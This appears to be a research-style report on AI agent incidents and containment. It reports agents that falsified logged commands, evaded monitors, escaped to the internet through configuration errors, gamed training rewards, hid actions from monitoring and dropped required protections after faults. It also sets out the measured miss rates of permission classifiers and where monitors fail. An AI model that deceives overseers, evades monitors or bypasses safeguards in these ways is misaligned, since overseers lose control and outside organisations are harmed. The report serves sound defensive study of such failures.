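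OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring whole sequences takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

It also depends on an accurate record. METR found that agents had made small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, listing a different command from the one that ran. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both claims can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received, and neither report establishes whether they are. The monitor's log should therefore come from the systems that carry out the commands.

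### The conditions for return

Both companies resumed work in stages. Much of the suspended work was reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

| Suspension | What stopped | Conditions for return | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model | Internal access | New evaluations, further training, a monitor tested on replays | Limited access, several weeks before 20 July |
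| OpenAI, August | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Stronger isolation, attack tests and wider monitoring | After two weeks, with many other workloads still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | A search for escape routes, repairs, no internet access in training | 1 October, after 11 days |
| Anthropic, July and August | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | A real-time classifier, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers, manual review of some environments | Evaluations and most RL by 31 August |

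Most of these conditions state which safeguards must be in place, but none includes a published pass mark, such as a maximum share of missed escape attempts. An outsider can therefore check whether a company announced a safeguard, but not whether it works well enough to justify returning the agent to service.

OpenAI's August conditions were not sufficient, and it had to pause again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, which is probably a mistake for 20 September, when the 11-day pause began.

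The September conditions were stricter in that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its environments before it resumed training. The agents succeeded, and OpenAI repaired the faults they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out a more difficult one.

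The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

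A check before restarting cannot catch a configuration error made a month later. Anthropic's rules for outside testers address this by requiring testers to verify the network settings before every evaluation. Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable, state in the prompt what the model may and may not access, and run a monitor that ends the exercise if the model exceeds those limits. Requiring solvable tasks addresses the incentive that OpenAI left in place when it restarted its evaluation on 7 July.

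Anthropic had already paused part of its training twice before the summer. In February it noticed that a model was learning to win rewards without doing the assigned tasks. It discarded three days of training and continued from an earlier checkpoint, a version rollback for a model still in development. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to production.

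Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff accepted that the alarm was genuine but underestimated how serious it was. Requiring a second person to agree before anyone dismisses a flag or lets a flagged run continue might have prevented these errors, but better detection would not have.

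### What had resumed by December 2026

OpenAI resumed frontier training and internal use on 1 October, with no internet access during training. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack was still disabled at the time of the technical report, and OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. News reports on the October restart mention neither of these measures.

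Anthropic's internal and external cyber evaluations and most of its RL training had resumed by 31 August. Some high-risk environments were still on hold pending manual review or an updated classifier, and Anthropic's post gives no date for their return.

### How far the accounts can be trusted

Nearly all the dates of detection and containment come from the company whose agent caused the harm. METR's review is the main outside check on the Hugging Face case, but it covers the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's response. OpenAI could redact non-public information and set the period under review, which excluded the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The three investigators spent six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

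METR also acknowledges that its editing was influenced by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions and credits OpenAI with sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts. The Medicare dates have somewhat better support, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. These document what happened after OpenAI's email, but the earlier dates still come from OpenAI.

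Three groups of incidents from two companies are too few for general comparisons of response times. They are also a small part of the total, since by October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If the unpublished cases were mostly trivial, the published ones exaggerate the usual harm. The table would also make detection look faster than it was if some unpublished intrusions took longer to discover.

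### The argument over limited deployment

OpenAI concludes from its experience with the long-running model that a company should release a new agent to a small group first, watch it closely and expand access as the company learns more about the agent. No fixed set of tests can anticipate everything an agent will do in real work. Limited use revealed failures that the tests had missed, and OpenAI wrote new tests based on them. OpenAI has also promised to slow or stop development whenever it cannot adequately safeguard a system, and it cites the August pause as an example of keeping that promise.

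Critics object that a company learns from limited use only if it acts on what it sees. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) says the company's report leaves broader questions about standards and governance unanswered.

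Others object that the company investigates itself. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wants a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US. If companies don't agree to this voluntarily, the commenter would consider requiring it by law for incidents above a set severity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings.

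OpenAI's argument is convincing for failures that stay inside the company or do little harm outside it, but much weaker for agents that can reach other people's systems. Hugging Face, Services Australia and the organisations in Anthropic's tests had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and most did not know they were in one. Restricting a model to a few employees does not protect outsiders if the agent can still reach the internet. The retailer's staged return is safer for outsiders because a person approves each of the first 500 emails before a customer receives it.

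## Experiments on automatic containment and rollback

In the incidents described so far, people did most of the containment and repair, which took them hours or days. Several research groups have built software that does part of this work automatically, sometimes within seconds. The field is still small. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory, state and governance in agents, classified 435 works and found a rollback mechanism in only 27.

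### Ways to undo an action

Suppose a guest asks a hotel's AI booking agent for a room on 12 March, but the agent books 12 May. It charges the guest's card €200 through an outside payment service, reserves the room in the hotel's own database and emails a confirmation. A receptionist notices the mistake 40 minutes later. By then, 15 other guests have made bookings.

The hotel could restore a snapshot, a copy of the database saved before the mistake. This would free the room but erase the 15 later bookings. The charge and the email would remain because they are outside the database. The hotel may also lose its record of the charge, which it needs for the refund.

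Replaying a log is more precise. Databases can record every change in order, so staff can restore the snapshot and then reapply every logged change except the agent's. This preserves the 15 bookings, provided that the log identifies which changes the agent made. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes a design for logging agents' work that gives each action an ID, a time, a source, a destination and a status, and tracks which later steps depended on earlier ones. If the agent's mistake pushed another guest into a more expensive room, a simple replay would put that guest back there.

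Compensating actions, such as a refund, also work outside the database. The developer assigns one to each of the agent's actions, and if the task fails, software runs them in reverse order. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, trace this method, the saga pattern, to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. The order matters because later actions can depend on earlier ones. If the agent had added breakfast to the reservation, the software would have to cancel the breakfast before the reservation. The software also needs details such as the payment number, so *SagaLLM* (2025) stores the inputs and outputs of every action.

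Strict reverse order would be wrong for the hotel's email, though. The correction should go out last, because sending it first would tell the guest about a refund that might still fail.

The remaining method is to hold actions back until something confirms them. The agent places a temporary hold on the room and on €200 of the guest's credit, and leaves the email in an outbox. If a check finds that the dates don't match the request, the hotel releases both holds and deletes the email. *Atomix* (2026) builds this into the software that runs an agent's tools by separating when a tool runs from when its effects become final, and notes that compensation cannot recall an email once it is sent.

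| Method | Card charge | Room | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot | Not undone | Undone, but the 15 later bookings disappear | Not undone |
| Replay the log without the agent's changes | Not undone | Undone | Not undone |
| Run compensating actions | Refunded, perhaps minus a fee | Cancelled | Corrected, but the guest has read it |
| Hold back until confirmed | Never happens | Never happens | Never happens |

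Holding actions back, which looks best in the table, works only if the check catches the mistake. A check that the card is valid would have let all three actions through. Holding actions back also slows every correct booking and keeps rooms from other guests during the wait, so a hotel might use it only for actions it can't reverse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying each action in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for non-compensable actions.

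A harness can also restore the agent itself to an earlier checkpoint, but the agent may then repeat actions it has already taken. For example, if it charged a card after the checkpoint, it will have no record of the charge and may charge the card again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found no general mechanism that keeps an agent's checkpoints consistent with payments, messages and other outside effects. In the tests for *ACRFence* (2026), the irreversible action was duplicated in all ten trials with a checkpoint restore and in none of the ten trials without one.

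### How agents recover without help

Agents already improvise repairs when a task fails partway through. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured how often these repairs do harm. They studied agents that write blocks of code that each make several changes through an API. If a block fails after some changes have taken effect, the agent rewrites it and continues.

The study sampled 200 candidate episodes from recorded runs of ten models in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps, and used the database state to confirm that 145 were partial executions. In 30 of the 143 whose outcome could be determined, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. After weighting for the sampling method, the study estimates the rate of such harm at 24.6%.

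One safeguard, searching for repeated calls, found only 41% of the harm and even missed a quarter of the duplications. Another is to attach an identifier to each request so that the service can ignore repeats. In a pilot of 17 episodes with one model, this made no detectable difference, because the model created a new identifier when it repeated an operation. The pilot is tiny, but the explanation is convincing. The harness should generate the identifier instead, for example from the booking number and the type of action.

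### Experiments with built-in undo

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests undo in a group of agents that repair failing cloud services. One agent runs up to 20 commands while no other agent may change anything. For each object the agent changes, the system saves the earlier state on a stack. It then scores the severity of the failure from the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If the score has risen, a separate undo agent works back through the stack and restores each object. In one illustration, a faulty repair raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

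They compared three versions on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures, using the GPT-4o model:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Try another repair without undoing the first | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

Retries alone solved one more problem than a single attempt, while retries with undo solved seven more. The benchmark is small and the model is old, but the difference is large, plausibly because without undo each failed repair leaves more damage for the next attempt to deal with. The results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are less informative. The system solved 9 of 18 problems, but in 8 problems it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared after a restart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may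 not work on real, persistent faults.

STRATUS rejects any command that has no matching undo or replaces it with a reversible one, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues say that their undo may not be enough for interactions with outside systems and some data inside applications. Their proof that the service never ends up worse assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. The severity score counts only what monitoring detects, so a repair that silently deleted a customer's record could pass as a success.

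RAC, a system built by Perera and colleagues, logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it and then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it compensates for all the completed actions in reverse order. The developer or the tool's MCP definition can specify which action compensates for another, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to guess the pair.

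In the hardest test, an agent books flights for three people, but the benchmark makes the third booking fail, so the agent has to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC managed this in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one of three. Two ordinary agents, one with recovery instructions, failed every time. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all four systems failed in every run. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but the results suggest that a better model is not automatically better at recovery. *UndoBench* (2026) has 36 workflows and 36 faults designed to measure recovery separately from general ability.

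Three of RAC's four creators work for the software company WSO2, and the team had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so an independent comparison would be useful. They also observed that, without limits on tokens and planning, SagaLLM got stuck in a loop on one scheduling problem and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. In a real hotel, each compensation could be a cancellation or a refund.

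RAC's main weakness is that it treats any tool for which it finds no compensation as having no side effects. It does this because it would otherwise raise errors for harmless operations such as printing text to a screen. In the booking example, RAC would refund the card and cancel the room but do nothing about the email. A safer default would be to alert a person whenever a tool without a compensation can reach anyone outside the company.

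### AIR: incident response inside the agent loop

The systems above respond when a call fails or a service gets worse. The hotel's agent had no such signal, because every call succeeded. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) designed *AIR* (Agent Incident Response) to detect this kind of harm from its meaning. They describe it as the first incident response framework for agents based on language models.

Each rule in AIR has a trigger, a check and a remediation. The trigger is a tool, the check is a plain-English description of an incident, and the remediation is the agent's instructions for responding. In one rule, the trigger is the tool that runs Python code, the check is whether a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory, and the remediation is to delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed.

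After each step of a task, AIR proceeds as follows:

1. It selects the rules whose trigger matches the tool the agent has just used.
2. The agent inspects its environment and judges whether the check describes what has happened.
3. If so, the agent carries out the remediation with its own tools and abandons the original task.
4. The agent writes a new blocking rule that describes plans likely to cause the same incident. In later tasks, AIR compares each plan with this rule and stops a matching action before it runs.

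In the example, the new rule blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders. The first incident of each kind still happens, because AIR's original checks run after the action. At PocketOS, such a check would have run only after the database was deleted.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on three types of agent. The code agent ran risky programming tasks from the RedCode benchmark, and the embodied agent handled objects in the simulated environment of SafeAgentBench. The computer-use agent worked in a browser on tasks from RiOSWorld, such as opening phishing emails. Researchers judged by hand whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked. These are the totals across their risk categories:

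| | Code | Embodied | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Tasks that led to an incident | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Incidents detected | 542 (96%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (94%) |
| Incidents repaired | 122 (22%) | 134 (94%) | 43 (91%) |
| Incidents followed by an effective blocking rule | 535 (94%) | 138 (97%) | 43 (91%) |

The response is faster than a person could respond. For the code agent, whose tasks took 10 seconds on average, the check took 7 seconds, the repair 11 and the new rule 49. For the browser agent, the check took 12 seconds and the repair 26.

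AIR slows down safe tasks, which took 1.44 times as long for the embodied agent (39.6 seconds instead of 27.4) and 1.40 times as long in the browser. To reduce the delay, Xiao and colleagues suggest running the check only when the code contains a risky pattern, such as a command to delete files, or giving it to a smaller model that works in parallel, but they tested neither option.

The blocking rules greatly reduced repeat incidents. In another experiment, the researchers ran a sample of risky tasks three times, keeping the new rules after each round. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 in 100 code tasks, from 67 to 5 to 2 in 100 embodied tasks, and from 8 to 1 to 0 in 50 browser tasks. This took only 9, 11 and 6 rules, respectively. But each round used the same tasks, so the experiment tests whether AIR prevents repeat incidents and gives little evidence about new kinds. Xiao and colleagues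 also report no test of how many harmless plans the rules would block. The rule about system directories, for instance, could stop an agent from copying a harmless configuration template.

### What AIR's success rates cover

Xiao and colleagues report in their abstract that detection, remediation and eradication (the new blocking rules) each succeed in more than 90% of cases. For the code agent, the remediation figure holds only if most incidents are excluded. They counted remediation in 7 of 25 risk categories, where the agent repaired all 122 incidents, and treated the other categories as irreversible. Those categories contained 445 incidents, including posting sensitive files online and deleting sensitive files, which are the kinds of harm an organisation would most want to undo.

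The line between the two groups is also debatable, because some of the "irreversible" categories are programming mistakes, such as a badly chosen random seed, that a developer could often correct. The 22% is therefore the share of incidents on which repair was tested, not an upper limit on what could be repaired or a failure rate.

Other figures in the paper don't quite agree. The introduction claims remediation rates above 95% across all the agents, but the embodied agent's table adds up to 134 of 143 incidents remediated, or 93.7%, and a later comparison gives 92.3%. The later comparison gives 97.7% for the browser agent, which is 43 of the 44 detected incidents. Including the three undetected incidents lowers the rate to 91.5%.

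Xiao and colleagues' explanation for missed incidents in code is also doubtful. In one category, the agent detected 19 of 30 incidents. They attribute such gaps to tasks in which the agent never produced the intended bug, but they define the 30 as tasks that did lead to an incident. Either some of the 30 don't belong in the count, or AIR missed 11 incidents.

AIR raised no false alarms in 50 safe embodied tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. The embodied test was demanding because each safe task, such as putting a potato in the microwave, closely resembled a risky one, such as putting a fork in it. But with samples this small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5.8% for embodied tasks and 8.2% for browser tasks (the upper 95% confidence limits). At 5.8%, an agent with 2,000 tasks a day would wrongly abandon 116 of them.

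The browser result is weaker still because the agent failed to complete 27 of the 35 tasks for reasons unrelated to AIR. When a run breaks down early, there is little to check against the rules. Counting only the eight completed tasks raises the upper limit to 31%.

Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of each risk, but a company has to write its rules before it knows what its agent will do wrong. To test whether a model could write the rules, they gave GPT-5 three of their own and some of the risky tasks as examples. With GPT-5's rules, the agents detected 85% of incidents in code, 96% in the embodied tasks and 89% in the browser. The browser agent repaired about 33 of 44 incidents (75%), compared with 91% under the human-written rules.

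Some of the model's rules were too narrow, such as one that covered a metal fork in the microwave but no other metal object. Others were too vague to identify any particular behaviour, or required something impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people should review such rules before use. Even these results probably overstate how well the model writes rules, since it had seen examples from the tests.

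### Retries that drop a safeguard

A repair can succeed and still leave the organisation less safe. Suppose the hotel's agent must run a fraud check before each charge, and the fraud service is down. The agent could wait, or it could find another way to charge the card. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents use this kind of workaround.

Ma and colleagues wrote 12 tasks that involved changing files, uploading files or querying databases. Each had a required protection, such as a backup before a change or a scan before an upload. Seven models attempted the tasks under three conditions: all services working, faults injected at random, and faults aimed at the protection itself. Of the 756 runs, 747 ended normally. The researchers judged them by the actual files, uploads and queries instead of the agents' reports.

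| | No faults | Random faults | Faults in the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended normally | 251 | 247 | 249 |
| Agent dropped the protection after a fault | – | 9 (3.6%) | 41 (16.5%) |
| Any loss of protection | 84 (33.5%) | 37.2% | 49.4% |

The agent still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs in which it dropped the protection after a fault. A company that measured only completed tasks would have counted those 39 runs as successful recoveries.

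The first column is just as worrying, because a third of the runs lacked a required protection even though nothing had failed. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, never dropped a protection after a fault, but only because it often ignored the protections from the start. Random faults hit the protection service less often than targeted ones, so the gap between 3.6% and 16.5% is partly due to how many agents encountered a fault. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 runs with targeted faults.

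A second experiment, with four models and 1,296 runs, found that clearer error messages did not help. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the message reported a failure, and in 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown status. In 68 runs, agents went ahead even after receiving verified evidence from a tool that the protection was missing. Repeated failures made DeepSeek V4 Pro much worse. It dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs after one injected failure and in 20 of 36 when there were up to three. Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

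A gate outside the model did work, by refusing the sensitive action until the protection was in place. In a third experiment of 864 runs, all 97 losses of protection occurred in runs without the gate. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly built gate should achieve this, and the result does not cover tools that bypass the gate.

The gate reduced task completion because agents often gave up after a refusal. With faults in the protection service, GPT-4o mini finished only 9 of 35 tasks behind the gate. When refusals also included an explanation of what was missing and how to obtain it, the model finished 21 of 33, all with the protection intact. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Qwen Plus gained less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had finished nearly every task without the explanation.

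Automatic retries therefore need a condition attached to the action. The hotel's payment tool should refuse any charge without a valid fraud check for that guest and amount, however the agent reached that step. The harness can retry the fraud check a few times, then should stop and alert someone. The tool also has to check permission again at the moment of the charge. In scripted tests, a version of the gate that relied on earlier approvals let through all 112 actions whose authorisation had since lapsed or changed, while a version that checked again stopped all 112.

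### Who should carry out the repair

AIR has the agent that caused an incident detect and repair it, so the agent may repeat its own error. If it misread March as May, it may well make the same mistake when it checks the booking. If planted text has redirected it, that text is still in its context while it judges whether anything went wrong. Xiao and colleagues did not compare AIR with a version in which a second model did the checking, so their results don't show how much this matters.

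AIR also conflicts with the retailer's playbook, which starts by halting the agent and revoking its mail credential, leaving it unable to repair anything. AIR's repairs can destroy evidence too. Under its rule for phishing emails, the agent deletes the message, which an investigator would want to read.

Xiao and colleagues' experiment shows that repair instructions written in advance help. When they removed the remediation from the rules and let the embodied agent work out its own repair, its success rate fell from 92% to 81% and the repair took 29% longer. This fits Trofimov and Novikov's finding that improvised recoveries often do harm.

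Xiao and colleagues propose that the agent report how confident it is and pass doubtful cases to a person or a separate check. They have not tested this, and it would miss the most dangerous cases, in which the agent is confident and wrong. Replit's agent, for example, told its user that a recoverable database could not be restored. It would be better to escalate based on facts that the agent doesn't judge, such as the amount of money involved or whether there is a known way to undo the action.

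*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) calls relying on people neither scalable nor practical, and instead trains a model on people's preferences between possible repairs. On a benchmark of 50 scenarios, including exposed personal data and malicious processes, this produced better repairs than using the untrained model or a fixed scoring guide. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents correct a substantial share of their own errors, typically within two steps, so halting them at every error would interrupt a lot of work they were about to correct.

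Both arguments are convincing for small mistakes that stay inside the system, but two steps are too many when the next one is a bank transfer. A person also doesn't have to make every correction by hand. If an agent has written 450 wrong values to a database, software can restore the old ones from the log, with a person approving the plan and checking a sample.

At the hotel, software with no language model could free the room, because it has an exact record of what to restore. It could also refund sums below a set limit, using a credential that the booking agent doesn't have. The receptionist would approve larger refunds and, once the cancellation and the refund have both gone through, send the guest the correction.

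## Controlled tests of blocking: false alarms and missed unsafe actions

If a check blocks an unsafe action before it runs, nobody has to undo it. To measure how often a check does this, testers need a set of actions already labeled unsafe or harmless. The best-documented check is auto mode, the permission classifier in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, because Anthropic published its error rates and outside researchers have since tested it themselves. Auto mode is also widely used. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code has started in auto mode by default on every plan since version 2.1.283.

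### The route of a tool call

A tool call in auto mode can pass through up to four steps:

1. Claude Code compares the call with a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and with the user's own allow rules. A call that matches runs at once.
2. A call that writes or edits a file inside the project folder also runs at once.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes outside the project. The filter answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
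4. If the filter flags the call, the same model reads the same input again, reasons about it and makes the final decision.

Auto mode suspends overly broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous calls skip the classifier. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks the user for guidance.

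The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. However, if the user never mentioned job abc123, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. When Anthropic included explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest unsafe actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

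### What the second stage gains and costs

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

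The second stage receives only the actions that the filter has flagged. It can release them but can't catch actions that the filter allowed, so adding it can only lower false positives and raise false negatives. Of the 10,000 real calls, the filter flagged about 850, and the second stage released about 810 of those. It also released about 39 of the synthetic leaks.

Whether the second stage is worth adding depends on how common unsafe calls are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 calls are unsafe and resemble the 52 overeager actions. The filter alone would block about 850 harmless calls and miss 1.3 unsafe ones. Both stages together would block 40 harmless calls and miss 3.4 unsafe ones. The second stage thus avoids about 390 needless blocks for each additional miss. A needless block usually makes the agent retry once, so the second stage is worthwhile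 if a miss does less damage than 390 retries. Deleting a test branch probably does less damage than that, but deleting a production database certainly does more.

The filter would be impractical on its own, though. With a false positive rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would be blocked 20 times in about 235 calls on average, and Claude Code would then stop it. At 0.4%, reaching 20 blocks would take about 5,000 calls.

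The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the other figures because it comes from only 52 actions. If it means 9 of 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% in the same row does not correspond to a whole number of actions, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. If a new version halved the miss rate to 8.5%, Anthropic would need to test each version on a separate set of about 240 actions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

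Unsafe actions are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt one in a real session and somebody has to notice. Even deliberate tests can fail to produce any. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) reports 288 Claude Code episodes with attacks written for the experiment. The agent proposed no harmful actions and the check being tested denied nothing, so the experiment could not measure whether the check worked.

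The 17% may be too low for two reasons. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, so the set leaves out actions that nobody recognised as unsafe. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on the same set, and tuned systems usually do somewhat worse on new cases.

The problem with the 0.4% is that Anthropic does not specify whether the 10,000 calls include those that skip the classifier. Including them can lower the rate a lot. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex's Auto-review on OpenAI's internal traffic. Auto-review refused 0.9% of the actions that reached it, but only 0.07% of all actions, because most actions never needed a review.

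In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something in the session for consent. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to overwrite the branch's history. The request was related to that action but did not authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no wording that did more good than harm.

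### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on requests that are easy to carry out too broadly. Its 128 prompts cover four kinds of task: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. In one prompt, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The system also contains jobs with similar names that belong to other tickets or other people, and an answer key lists which jobs the agent may cancel. The prompts vary in how explicit the request is, how many objects it could cover, and whether it concerns a low-impact or high-impact system.

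The agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus compared each action with the answer key. A person independently labelled 50 of them and agreed with Opus on 44.

| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
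| Skipped the classifier | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 81.0% runs from 73.8% to 87.4%, so chance does not explain the distance from Anthropic's 17%.

In the first row, the classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it judged and 32% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks a block was no evidence that an action was unsafe. Service restarts inflate the number of harmless blocks, because the agent retried blocked commands one by one and each retry counted again. Without the restarts, the classifier still blocked about 30% of each group.

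It also became stricter when the stakes were higher, without becoming more accurate. From low-impact to high-impact systems, its false negative rate over all actions fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm risky actions in such systems instead of refusing them.

The paper also reports that the classifier missed 77.6% of unsafe actions when the request covered many objects and 94.4% when it named a single one. This would make sense if the classifier treated bulk operations as suspicious, but the evidence is weak because the confidence intervals overlap, contrary to the paper's claim, and the mix of tasks differs between the groups.

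The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode and 38 with no permission checks. The gain came from service restarts, where safe completions rose from 14 to 19 of 32. Each prompt was run only once, so the overall difference of four tasks could easily be chance.

### Why the rates differ so much

Actions that skip the classifier account for only a small part of the gap. Leaving them out lowers the false negative rate from 81.0% to 70.3%, which is still about four times Anthropic's figure. They matter most in the task of deleting stored files, where the agent often could not find the expected command and edited the list of files directly. Such edits made up 49 of the 78 unsafe actions that got through in that task. Reviewing the edits later through version control does not help if another system acts on the edited file first, which is common where project files define servers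 and permissions but rare in an ordinary program.

The choice of scenarios probably matters more. The overeager actions in Anthropic's data happened in ordinary work, and some in its incident log are quite conspicuous, such as the search for other access tokens. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the two commands look alike. The difference is who owns the job. The agent learns this from a tool result that the classifier does not receive, so in some of these cases the classifier could not have determined the right answer.

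Differences in labelling can also add false positives. Anthropic instructs its classifier that "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion. The stress test's answer key treats a similarly worded request as permission to delete every branch that matches it. A classifier that follows Anthropic's rule and refuses the deletion is therefore scored as making an error. A company has to decide what its users' requests authorise before it can calculate its rate of false alarms or of missed unsafe actions.

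Vague requests also raise the base rate of unsafe actions. In the stress test, 56% of the attempted changes were unsafe, a rate too high for companies to tolerate in daily work. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a larger benchmark by some of the same researchers, reports a similar level in three coding agents that ran without approval of each action. The agents acted on the wrong object or too broadly in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. False positive and false negative rates do not directly depend on the base rate, but a test with many unsafe actions usually has many difficult ones too.

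The miss rate of auto mode therefore depends on how it is used, and neither 17% nor 81% applies in general. A developer who works alone in one project will probably see a rate closer to the one in Anthropic's test. A team that gives an agent short instructions about systems it shares with other teams should expect a rate closer to the one in the stress test. Both tests measured the classifier as it was in spring 2026. Anthropic has since added rules on where data may go and a category of actions that the classifier must never approve. The classifier also now receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard work.

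### People and the classifier on the same commands

The usual alternative to a classifier is a person who approves each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a comparison of the two. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also put the same commands to auto mode. The complete table follows from the published counts:

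| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Putting a person behind the classifier would have raised its share only to 89.6%, or 943 commands, because the testers rejected just 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

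The testers also did worse as the session went on, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful than the others.

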